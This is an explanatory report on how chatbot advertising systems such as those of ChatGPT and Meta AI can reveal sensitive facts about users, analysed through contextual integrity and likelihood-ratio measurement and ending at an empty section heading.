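# Sensitive inferences in advertising based on chatbot conversations

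## How chatbots choose ads from what people tell them

Chatbot advertising is the practice of choosing ads based on what people write to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI. In December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began using conversations with its assistant to pick ads for its social networks. OpenAI put its first ads under ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

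People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, religious doubts and sex lives. OpenAI promises that advertisers never see the text of users' conversations. But ad systems work by drawing conclusions, which can reach people who never see the text. For example, software can infer that someone who asks about folic acid and car seats is pregnant, even if she hasn't said so. A sensitive inference is a conclusion like this about a person's health, finances, beliefs, sexuality or similar matters, whether or not the person ever stated the fact. Where such inferences might arise, and who might learn them, depends on how the ads are chosen.

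### Buying an online ad

An advertiser who wants to sell meal kits gives a platform (the company that runs the service and selects the ads) a short text, a picture and the address of the landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad. The advertiser also sets a budget and a maximum price, and describes the people or moments it wants to reach. Each time a person opens a page with room for an ad, the platform's software gathers the ads that fit, runs an auction among them in a fraction of a second and displays the winner.

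Advertisers usually pay by the thousand views or by the click. Qiu and Mei (2026) define these prices as CPM and CPC in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. At a CPM of $60, each view costs six cents, and if one viewer in a hundred clicks, each click costs $6. Platforms also let advertisers aim for conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups and similar results, and then steer the ad toward people who seem likely to convert.

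Types of advertising differ mostly in how they match ads to people. Search engines use the words in a query, and social networks use a record of what someone has liked, watched and bought. Chatbots can use conversations in which people explain what they are trying to do and why. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, telling marketers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that people no longer type a few keywords but describe their goals and the constraints they face. A constraint can be a budget or an allergy, so the detail that makes a chat valuable to advertisers also makes it revealing.

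### One ad in ChatGPT, from the question to the bill

OpenAI illustrates ads in ChatGPT with a harmless example. Someone asks for help with a potluck dinner, and a card marked as sponsored appears below the planning tips, advertising an enchilada kit from a shop called Heirloom Groceries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) also uses recipes to explain how ads are chosen. A person researching recipes may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery.

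OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT only on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts have no ads, and neither do accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Ads also don't appear in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI uses filters meant to keep ads out of chats on sensitive topics such as health and politics.

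The advertiser, Heirloom Groceries, has written its ad's title and copy, uploaded a picture and chosen a landing page. It has probably also added context hints, which describe the conversations in which its ad should appear, such as "people planning dinner for a group." OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a help page for advertisers, that hints guide the matching but don't work as exact keywords or guarantee anything about particular conversations.

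OpenAI uses language models to match ads to conversations, and it described the design in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This lets the system find an ad for an enchilada kit for a person who asked what to bring to a potluck and never mentioned Mexican food. A language model then interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the model interprets intent over several turns, so a later message can change the meaning of an earlier one.

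Ads are chosen separately from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. This separation protects the honesty of the answer but does little for privacy, because the ad system still receives the conversation.

What else the ad system uses depends on a setting called ad personalization. With it off, OpenAI uses the current thread plus basic context such as general location and language. Turning it on adds past chats, memory (the facts ChatGPT stores about a user) and ad history. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, also lists ChatGPT's own personalized replies among the added inputs. Suppose the potluck planner asked for gluten-free baking tips in the spring. If ChatGPT now opens its answer with a remark about cooking without gluten, the old fact is in the current thread, where the ad system can use it. The ad controls show users their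 ad history and the topics OpenAI uses for relevance, and a separate switch excludes past chats and memory. Deleted ad data can take up to 30 days to disappear from OpenAI's servers.

The auction comes next. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and its help page gives no formula, but the textbook version goes like this. Each ad has a maximum bid *b* and a relevance score *r*, and the ad with the highest product *b* × *r* wins. The winner pays only what it needed to stay ahead of the runner-up, which is the runner-up's product divided by the winner's own relevance score. Say Heirloom bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a grocery delivery service bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6. The products are 3.6 and 3.0. Heirloom wins with the lower bid, and a click costs it 3.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $3.33. (These bids are realistic: OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with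 a maximum of $3 to $5 per click.)

In this formula, the advertiser supplies *b* and the platform supplies *r*. A chatbot platform gets *r* largely from the conversation. This matters for privacy because that one score reflects most of what the system has concluded about the person. OpenAI says it selects ads for expected outcomes as well as relevance. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that campaigns that pay by the click or aim for outcomes were the majority by the end of August 2026. In principle, a system that learns from purchases could target pregnant people without a category named "pregnant" if people with similar chats keep buying the same vitamins.

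If the person clicks the ad, Heirloom's website opens, often through a link with a tracking parameter, a tag that identifies the ad. Heirloom pays its $3.33 and later receives a report of total views, clicks and sales.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a new kind of ad called Sponsored Agents. Clicking one opens a conversation with a chatbot that the business sponsors. Under OpenAI's rule for messages to advertisers, the business sees whatever the person sends it directly and nothing from the earlier chat. The rule is sensible, but a person who has just explained a problem to ChatGPT may well explain it again to the sponsored chatbot.

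### The rollout, and settings that differ by country

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and began testing them with logged-in adults in the United States on 9 February. On 26 March it said that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow. On 7 May it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea to the list, and by 11 August ads had launched in all five. Thirty-one European countries followed on 24 August, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. An expansion in October brought the total to 89 countries.

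Buying a ChatGPT ad became much easier over the same months. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* gives the launch terms as $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, or about 3.3 million views. Few small businesses could afford that minimum. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that OpenAI opened its self-service tool in May to American advertisers of every size outside restricted categories. The ad-technology company Criteo, which has about 17,000 clients, joined as an intermediary by March, and Amazon's advertisers gained access to ChatGPT in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*. According to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, advertisers also set budgets and place bids through those two firms' software, while OpenAI's ads system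 keeps control on its side. A researcher, or someone with worse motives, can now run an experiment with a very specific context hint, which only a big brand could have done in February.

The settings vary by country, mostly because privacy law does. OpenAI has not yet introduced personalized ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Digiday reported that, under the privacy policy OpenAI updated as ads reached Britain, the company asks Free and Go users for consent before it personalizes their ads. People who refuse get ads based on the current conversation and a little context. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives the example of a person shopping for a mattress without personalized ads. ChatGPT picks the ad using the topic, a rough location and the type of device, and does not use earlier chats. The settings are less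 restrictive in the United States, where by May advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in.

The list of signals OpenAI says it uses to choose ads has grown, so the dates of its statements matter. In January the company described showing a relevant product based on the current conversation. In February it added past chats and past interactions with ads. By August it had introduced targeting by place and "custom audiences", which let an advertiser use a list of customers' emails or other identifiers to reach or exclude particular users. The February announcement had also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Those guardrails can coexist with the newer targeting options, but whether they do is an empirical question.

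### Meta sends the chat to another screen

Meta also chooses ads from chatbot conversations, but it shows them in people's feeds. Since 16 December 2025, the company has used typed and spoken exchanges with Meta AI to personalize both the ads and the ordinary posts people see on its apps. In Meta's (2025) example, a person chats with Meta AI about hiking, Meta concludes that the person is interested in hiking, and the feed may begin to show hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta compares this to what already happens when someone likes a hiking page.

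The comparison is fair about how the system works. It seems less accurate about what people think they are doing, since someone who likes a page on Facebook knows that the act is at least partly public, while someone who asks an assistant a question mostly doesn't think of it as an act on Facebook. Users can also more easily guess why they are seeing an ad when it sits below the words that prompted it, as in ChatGPT, than when an ad for boots appears between two holiday photos, perhaps days later and on a different device.

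Users have less control over this in Meta AI than in ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) noted that people can limit ads on certain topics or block individual advertisers, but can only stop Meta from using their conversations by not using the assistant. Meta does not use a person's Meta AI chats on WhatsApp to personalize its other apps unless that person has added WhatsApp to the Accounts Center, where people link their Meta accounts. Meta also says it does not use conversations about certain subjects, including health and religious views, to show ads. The change excluded chats from before 16 December and did not apply at launch in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It still covers a very large number of conversations, since Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users at the time of the announcement.

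### Google, Microsoft and a company that abstains

Qiu and Mei compared the main assistants as of May 2026, using the companies' own documents. Google places ads above, below and in some markets inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, and draws them from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Microsoft puts ads below the answers of its Copilot assistant and uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger them. It also adds a line, which it calls an "ad voice", explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. This helps transparency, but it can also leave a written trace of the chat's subject on the screen. The search company Perplexity displays product cards but says advertisers cannot pay to appear in its related products. For Google's Gemini apps, xAI's Grok, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation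 of paid ads inside the assistant.

Anthropic, by contrast, has said that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that the user didn't ask for. Without an ad system, chats can't leak through one. Anthropic still holds the chats, as does any company that runs an assistant on its own servers.

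### What the companies say in their defense

Chatbot companies have a real financial reason to show ads, because running a chatbot for a billion people is expensive and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI says ads keep the Free and Go plans fast and allow looser usage limits. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, made a moral case for them at Davos in January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported her remarks that the company's mission is to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Ads can also be useful to the people who see them, and they help small firms reach people who would otherwise never have heard of them.

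Critics doubt OpenAI's stated motive for introducing ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that chief executive Sam Altman called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and links the company's reversal to internal projections of a $14 billion loss. Both explanations can be true, but neither shows how well the system protects privacy, since a company that badly needs revenue may still build it carefully.

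OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, chat history, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations, IP addresses or sensitive information, and that it does not sell user data to them. Advertisers receive totals instead. Users can turn off personalization, clear their ad data, pay for a plan without ads, or turn off ads on the Free plan in exchange for fewer messages and no image tools. In March the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that dismissal rates were low, but it published no figures.

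These promises cover what OpenAI shares with advertisers. The ad system still draws conclusions from chats, such as when it matches an enchilada kit to a potluck. A ban on sharing sensitive information also doesn't address what an advertiser can infer when a particular person clicks a particular ad.

### Four parties who might learn something

The person planning dinner might instead ask for low-potassium recipes without mentioning kidneys. Doctors often recommend a low-potassium diet to people with kidney disease, but the filter for health topics could treat the request as an ordinary cooking question and allow an ad for a line of low-potassium ready meals.

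The platform can learn the most because it holds the whole conversation and, depending on the settings, earlier conversations, stored memories and a record of the ads the person hid or clicked. It can infer that the person is probably a kidney patient, or it can favor certain ads as though it had, without anyone at the company writing that down.

The advertiser does not see the chat, but it knows which ad brought a visitor to its website and which context hints it gave for that ad. If the visitor places an order, the advertiser also gets their name and address.

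Outside companies may have code on the chat page or the advertiser's landing page that measures visits, detects fraud or follows people from site to site. These companies can sometimes connect a visit with what they already know about the same browser. OpenAI counts more than 50 technology and measurement partners, though a partner does not necessarily have code on the chat page.

An ad can also reveal sensitive information to people who see the screen, such as a colleague at the next desk or a parent who shares the tablet, even if they have no access to the user's data. ChatGPT shows the ad directly below the conversation, so the ad may reveal little more than the conversation does. In an Instagram feed, an ad for kidney-friendly dinners would appear without the conversation, and anyone holding the phone might infer that the user has kidney disease.

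## Deciding what counts as a leak

If the person asking for low-potassium recipes clicks the ad for ready meals and orders a week's supply, a privacy campaigner might say that the ad leaked a kidney diagnosis. A marketer might reply that nothing leaked, since nobody at the meal company read the chat. Both could point to the same test results, so an assessor needs a standard before running any tests. Two useful standards are a norm test, which compares a flow of information with what people in that setting are entitled to expect, and a probability test, which measures how much an observer learned.

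### Contextual integrity

The norm test comes from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, who wanted to explain what was wrong with surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit cameras and the cards that stores use to track shoppers. Older theories did not handle these cases well because they protected private facts, and a street camera records only what any passer-by could see. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed judging each flow of information by the norms of the setting it belongs to. Some of these norms cover which facts it is appropriate to reveal. At a medical visit, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Other norms, which Nissenbaum calls norms of distribution, govern where the facts may go next.

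Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), from which the university consortium Internet2 has posted extracts, turned this into a method. In the book, the right to privacy is neither a right to secrecy nor a right to control information. It is a right to live in a world where our expectations about the flow of personal information are mostly met. To say exactly what a norm permits, an analyst fills in five parameters:

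- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent", "because the law requires it" or "for sale"

Under contextual integrity, changing the subject, sender, recipient, type of information or terms of sharing can turn an ordinary flow of information into a violation. A priest who hears a confession has done nothing wrong, but a priest who repeats it to a neighbor has, even though the subject and the type of information are the same. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, similarly argues that one company recording your shopping cart on ten different days is not equivalent, for privacy, to ten strangers each glimpsing it on one of those days.

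In this theory, consent is only one transmission principle among many, whereas on websites the privacy question is usually considered settled once a user clicks "agree" to the company's policy.

### One question about debt, four flows

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she owes $14,000 on three credit cards and has missed two payments, and asks what to do. Below the answer, she sees an ad for a loan that would combine the three debts, and she clicks it. Information about her has moved, or soon will, in four ways.

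| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to chatbot | The woman | OpenAI, as provider of an assistant | Her debts and missed payments, in her own words | She gives it freely to get advice |
| Chatbot to ad selector | OpenAI, as provider of an assistant | OpenAI, as seller of ads | Search queries, embeddings and a model's reading of what she needs | Terms of service and her ad settings |
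| Click to lender | Her browser | The lender | A visit, plus a tracking parameter | She chose to click |
| Report to lender | OpenAI | The lender | Totals of views, clicks and sales | An advertising contract that allows only totals |

She is the subject of the first three flows. The subject of the report is everyone who saw the ad, which protects her if there were 50,000 of them and much less if there were six. (If she had asked about her brother's debts, he would also be a subject, and he agreed to nothing.)

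The first flow is hard to fault, since a person who wants advice about debt has to describe the debt. The second may still be a leak even though the information never leaves the company, because Nissenbaum's actors are people and organizations in particular roles, and OpenAI switches from adviser to ad seller. The five parameters describe this awkwardly, because the real change is in how the information is used. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, because a company can buy another and so acquire data that it could not have obtained directly.

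In the third flow, the lender can conclude from a click that the woman is probably struggling with debt. That conclusion could fall under the norms for clicks or the norms for financial trouble. Nissenbaum discusses this problem using the well-known case of the retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. She argues that a derived fact keeps its own norms, although businesses tend to assume that if they may hold the purchase records, they may also hold whatever they derive from them. If anything, the norms about pregnancy should also apply to the purchases of vitamins and toiletries that reveal it. By the same reasoning, a lender that infers missed payments from a click should treat that conclusion as if the woman had told it about them in confidence.

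The promise that advertisers never see raw chats restricts only one parameter in the table, the type of information, and rules out only one type. It doesn't apply to the first two flows, where advertisers receive nothing. In the other two, it doesn't limit what a click or a small total can reveal, or restrict how the lender keeps or combines what it learns. OpenAI's fuller list of what it withholds, which includes names, email addresses and sensitive information, still restricts only the type of information.

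Whether the second flow is a violation depends on the setting. If the woman's chat is like a session with a debt counselor, the flow is a violation, because a counselor who passed her story to a colleague selling ads to lenders would plainly breach the norms. If the chat is more like a web search, the flow may be acceptable, since search engines have matched queries with lenders' ads for two decades. Nissenbaum says that contexts are made up of roles, activities and purposes, and warns against thinking of them as places. On that view, the chatbot isn't itself a context. Someone who asks it for the average credit card rate is searching, but if she describes her missed payments to the same chatbot and asks what to do, she is seeking financial advice. This seems right to me as a reading of the theory, though OpenAI could fairly answer that it never took on a counselor's duties.

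### Objections to the theory

The most common complaint about contextual integrity is that it favors custom. Nissenbaum concedes in her 2010 book that the basic version is "inherently conservative", because it flags every departure from established practice. She therefore treats a departure as only a provisional violation until the analyst has compared the old practice with the new one on three points: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. For example, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to health officials. This departs from strict confidentiality, but Nissenbaum accepts it because it serves the aims of health care.

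The debt ad could pass the same review. A cheaper loan might be what the woman needs, and getting people out of debt is the purpose of financial advice. But lenders pay for the click whether or not the loan is good for her. An assessor would have to check what the lenders who buy such ads charge.

A harder version of the objection is that customs often suit the powerful. Nissenbaum raises it herself. She presumes that established norms reflect a settled compromise among many interests, and hopes that if they don't, a clear-eyed evaluation will expose the "tyranny of convention". But an evaluator whom the platform pays may not expose it.

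Norms also change, and a company can help change them by continuing a practice until people get used to it. A small survey shows why familiarity shouldn't decide what counts as a leak.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that, of 48 people asked in April 2025, 56.3% expected ads in chatbots' answers within a year, but only 4.2% rated such ads acceptable. People can expect a practice without accepting it. In the 2010 book, the expectations that matter rest on both habit and confidence that the flows support moral and political principles.

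Some practices have no precedent to compare with. Nissenbaum says she came to appreciate how many such practices there are, and she now allows an analyst to map the flow of information and go straight to evaluating it.

Finally, people disagree about what the norms are, partly because the questions they are asked are vague. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which all five parameters affected people's judgments, and people interpreted descriptions that left some out in different ways. "Should chatbots share data about debt?" has no clear answer until someone says with whom, and on what terms. Other disagreements remain however much detail is given, and she accepts that people will argue about the purposes of a setting such as health care. An assessor can at least find out what users consider a leak.

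### Where users draw the line

For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth and aged 18 to 45, and half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal. When the researchers raised the subject, all 18 said that chatbots infer personal details, such as whether someone is pregnant, and 13 were comfortable with that. Yet 12 worried that companies would sell the data, leading to intrusive ads. At least seven people were therefore comfortable with the chatbot's inferences but worried about the data being sold, as contextual integrity would predict.

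Privacy fears can also keep a setting from serving its purpose. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's. Fifteen of the 18 people interviewed had withheld information from chatbots, and one wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to. Ads weren't the only reason, since many participants also worried about the police and the government. With 18 interviews and no attempt at a representative sample, the study can't show how common any of this is.

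Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) measured a similar divide in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They built a tool that drew conclusions from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these conclusions. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the platform using a conclusion to improve later conversations and 2.58 with advertisers using it to target ads. Participants were least willing to share conclusions about their relationships and most willing to share those about their interests.

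A larger survey seems to contradict this. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, varying who received their conversations, why, and on what terms. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings, but the recipient and the purpose did not. Users rated sharing with a hospital no better than sharing with an insurance company, and sharing for research no better than sharing for advertising. But every scenario involved sending conversations to an outside party, and users disliked nearly all of them, rating their appropriateness 37.6 out of 100 on average. The two studies are consistent if users care a great deal about whether information leaves the platform and much less about which outsider gets it.

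Neither study directly measured the second flow in the debt example, in which the platform uses the conversation to choose ads. Monteiro and colleagues point out that their questions paired each recipient with one typical use, so nobody rated the platform as an ad seller. This is unfortunate because every chatbot with ads depends on that flow.

An experiment with 179 people suggests that an assessor can't just wait for complaints. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that profiled its users and worked ads for suitable products into its answers. They told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group got no ads, one got unlabeled ads, and one got ads with a "Sponsored" link, and each group was split between a stronger and a weaker model. Everyone did three set tasks and one of their own choosing,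 then chatted freely for three minutes.

About half of the people who got the label did not notice it, and no more than four clicked it. Participants even rated the stronger model as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than without ads. Their opinions became more negative once the questions turned to advertising. One person who opened the label and saw the profile behind it, including the character traits the system had inferred, called it "creepy". These ads were inside the answers, whereas ChatGPT's appear on separate cards, so the figures on noticing ads don't carry over. But it is probably still true that people rarely object to a flow of information they haven't noticed, so low complaint or dismissal rates are weak evidence that users accept it.

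### Measuring a leak with odds

Surveys can show which flows people mind, but they can't show how much a lender learns from a click. Probability can. The prior is the probability, before the observation, that the sensitive fact is true. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest with odds, where a probability of 5% becomes odds of 1 to 19:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

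The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the sensitive fact is true, divided by its probability if the fact is false. A ratio of 1 means the observer learned nothing about the fact, and a ratio below 1 means the fact is less likely than before.

Suppose that, in the debt example, 5% of a million users are behind on their card payments. The lender's context hint is "people struggling with card debt", so the ad reaches 20% of those who are behind and 2% of everyone else. Among the people who see it, 3% of those who are behind and 2% of the others click.

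Of the 50,000 people who are behind on their payments, 10,000 see the ad and 300 click. Of the other 950,000, 19,000 see it and 380 click. The lender gets 680 visitors, and 300 of them, or 44%, are behind. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. People who are behind are 10 times as likely to see the ad and, having seen it, 1.5 times as likely to click, so the likelihood ratio is 15. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 15 gives odds of 15 to 19, or a probability of 44%.

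Most of that rise comes from the platform's matching. If the same ad had gone to everyone equally, only the factor of 1.5 would apply, and the posterior would be about 7%. The lender never sees the chats, but the ad selector uses them to choose who gets the ad, so a click gives the lender much of the selector's information.

The ratio describes the ad system, but the prior depends on who is looking. The platform, the advertiser, outside companies and people near the screen start with different knowledge, so the same ad can leave them with very different beliefs. The prior also depends on how rare the trait is. If only one person in 10,000 has a disease, an observation with a ratio of 50 raises the probability to about 0.5%. An observer would still be wrong to assume that a particular person has it, but an advertiser could use the signal to find a group with 50 times the usual rate.

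Researchers can estimate part of the ratio with scripted test accounts, by comparing how often an ad appears after a chat about debt and after a similar chat about something else. Suppose 30 of 100 debt accounts get the ad and none of the 100 comparison accounts do. Zero sightings in 100 independent tries are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the fair conclusion is a ratio of roughly 10 or more rather than an infinite one. Differential privacy limits a similar ratio in advertisers' reports, and a number called epsilon sets the limit.

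### When the two tests disagree

A high likelihood ratio isn't always a violation. If the ad reads "Behind on your cards? Compare loans," the lender learns a lot from a click, but the woman knows that, as she would if she walked into the lender's office. Suppose instead that an ad for a budgeting app reads "Plan your month" but uses the context hint "people who have missed card payments". The click might have the same ratio of 15, but she thinks she has revealed only an interest in budgeting. The probability test gives the two ads the same score, but the norm test distinguishes them because the second advertiser gets the information without her knowledge.

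The norm test can also find a violation when the ratio is 1. The woman told ChatGPT outright that she had missed two payments, so OpenAI learns nothing new about her debts when the ad selector reads the chat. This may still be a violation, because she gave the information to get advice and the company used it to sell ads. The ratio would also be 1, and the norm test could still find a violation, if OpenAI sent her chat to a bank that already had her credit file.

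Conclusions can also be false. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes language models that assume a person asking about software development is a man, or that a fluent English speaker in Nigeria is in the United States. A participant in the study by Kaleva and colleagues feared that a system would see an old question about abortion, and later a miscarriage, and wrongly conclude that she had ended the pregnancy. Under a probability test that counts only correct guesses, this would not be a leak. In the debt example, 380 of the 680 visitors are not behind on their payments, but a lender that treats all 680 as desperate may offer them worse terms. Assessors should therefore record what an observer is likely to conclude about people, as well as how often the conclusion is true.

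## Measuring what a platform can infer from conversations

The platform sees more than the other three parties who might learn something about a chatbot user, so an assessment starts there. It can learn a sensitive fact when the user states it or when software infers it from other things the user wrote. Researchers have measured both.

### How often people disclose sensitive matters

Published estimates run from about 2% to more than 70%, mostly because researchers count different things.

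*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examines 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. Software found names, email addresses or other identifiers in over 70% of queries. That figure overstates the problem, since the software also flagged names in made-up stories and mistook bits of code for web addresses. It also missed sensitive topics that contain no identifiers, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 look for such topics, and it found them in almost 15% of conversations, with health care in 4.1% and politics or religion in 0.7%. WildChat's users knew they were sharing their chats, which may have made some of them careful, while free access may have attracted people with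 requests they wouldn't make elsewhere.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier on a representative sample of conversations, 1.5 million of them according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, a co-author, wrote in his newsletter forklightning that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages. But the classifier gave each message a single topic. If someone pastes in a letter to a divorce lawyer and asks for better wording, the message counts as editing, which accounted for 10.6% of messages. So the 1.9% measures what people ask for, and they may disclose much more while asking.

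Health comes up more often than the WildChat sample suggests. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) put the number of people asking health and wellness questions at over 230 million a week, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) put it at more than 300 million, or roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's users. Early testers had a separate space for health, but more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, such as when someone planning dinners mentioned an allergy. An ad system that stays out of the health section would therefore still encounter health information.

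OpenAI says it doesn't use the medical records people connect to ChatGPT, or the chats that draw on them, to target ads. But ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations, and when ad personalization is on, memories can help choose ads. A useful test would check whether a memory such as "is cutting down on potassium" affects which ads a person sees.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* provides the best evidence about individuals. It analyzes the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about jobs, education and habits. Physical health accounted for 3.9% of the flagged messages, or about 1.3% of all messages. Only about 470 messages concerned the writer's sexual orientation.

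The 1.3% rate is per message. If health came up at random at that rate, a person who sent 200 messages would have a 93% chance of mentioning it at least once. The actual share of such people is lower because some people write about health constantly and others never do. An assessor should still ask what fraction of people have disclosed something sensitive, since one message is enough to do so.

### Guessing what nobody wrote

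*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can infer personal traits from online comments cheaply and on a large scale. In an invented example, a user of the forum site Reddit complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane to keep clear of the trams. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and recorded whatever they could tell from them about eight traits, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of a human reader. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

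The researchers picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored the models only on traits that a human reader had worked out. GPT-4's 85.5% therefore shows that it could match a careful human reader, but not that it could infer the traits of 85% of people.

The study of donated histories is a stricter test, because its participants reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers first removed every message in which a model detected an explicit self-description. Llama 3.3, an open model that was already old by 2026, then guessed the three traits from the remaining messages. The researchers scored the guesses from 0 to 1 using weighted F1, which penalizes both missing members of a group and wrongly including others. Llama scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common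 answer. For most people, the model settled on the right country and gender within the first 5% of their messages.

The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses about education, age and voting, but searches gave better ones about religion, income and gender.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages that current models write for a user reveal the user's sensitive traits. The researchers gave assistants made-up memories of a user, including records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistants then wrote routine messages for the user, such as a reply about a hotel booking, and a second model guessed the trait from the message alone. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records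 and subtracted the result.

When told to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the user's trait in its messages. A second model guessing from those messages still had the trait among its top three guesses 25.2 percentage points more often than in the control condition. A trial counted as a success if any of five sampled messages gave the trait away. The increase was about 16 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Clues to pregnancy included pasteurized food, alcohol-free drinks and a seat with easy access to a restroom. An ad system that turns chats into search queries, as OpenAI's does, could similarly reveal a pregnancy if it removed the word "pregnant" but kept "pasteurized".

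### Rewriting the text

One defense is to remove the clues before anyone reads the text. Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial anonymizing tool that deleted places, dates, ages, organizations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on comments that stated facts outright. It hardly helped with the comments that human readers had found hardest, where accuracy fell from 69% to 62%.

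Newer methods, such as the adversarial anonymization that *GRASP* (2026) builds on, use one model to guess the writer's traits and another to edit out whatever revealed them, then repeat the process. People who don't want to send their private text to another company would need to run this on their own computers, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that such methods can ruin the text when they run on small local models. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that rewriting text reduces inference but doesn't prevent it.

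A more basic difficulty with chatbots is that the assistant often needs the revealing detail to do its job, whereas forum readers can do without a writer's hometown. If software strips "low-potassium" from a kidney patient's request for low-potassium recipes, she gets recipes she can't eat.

### What memory adds

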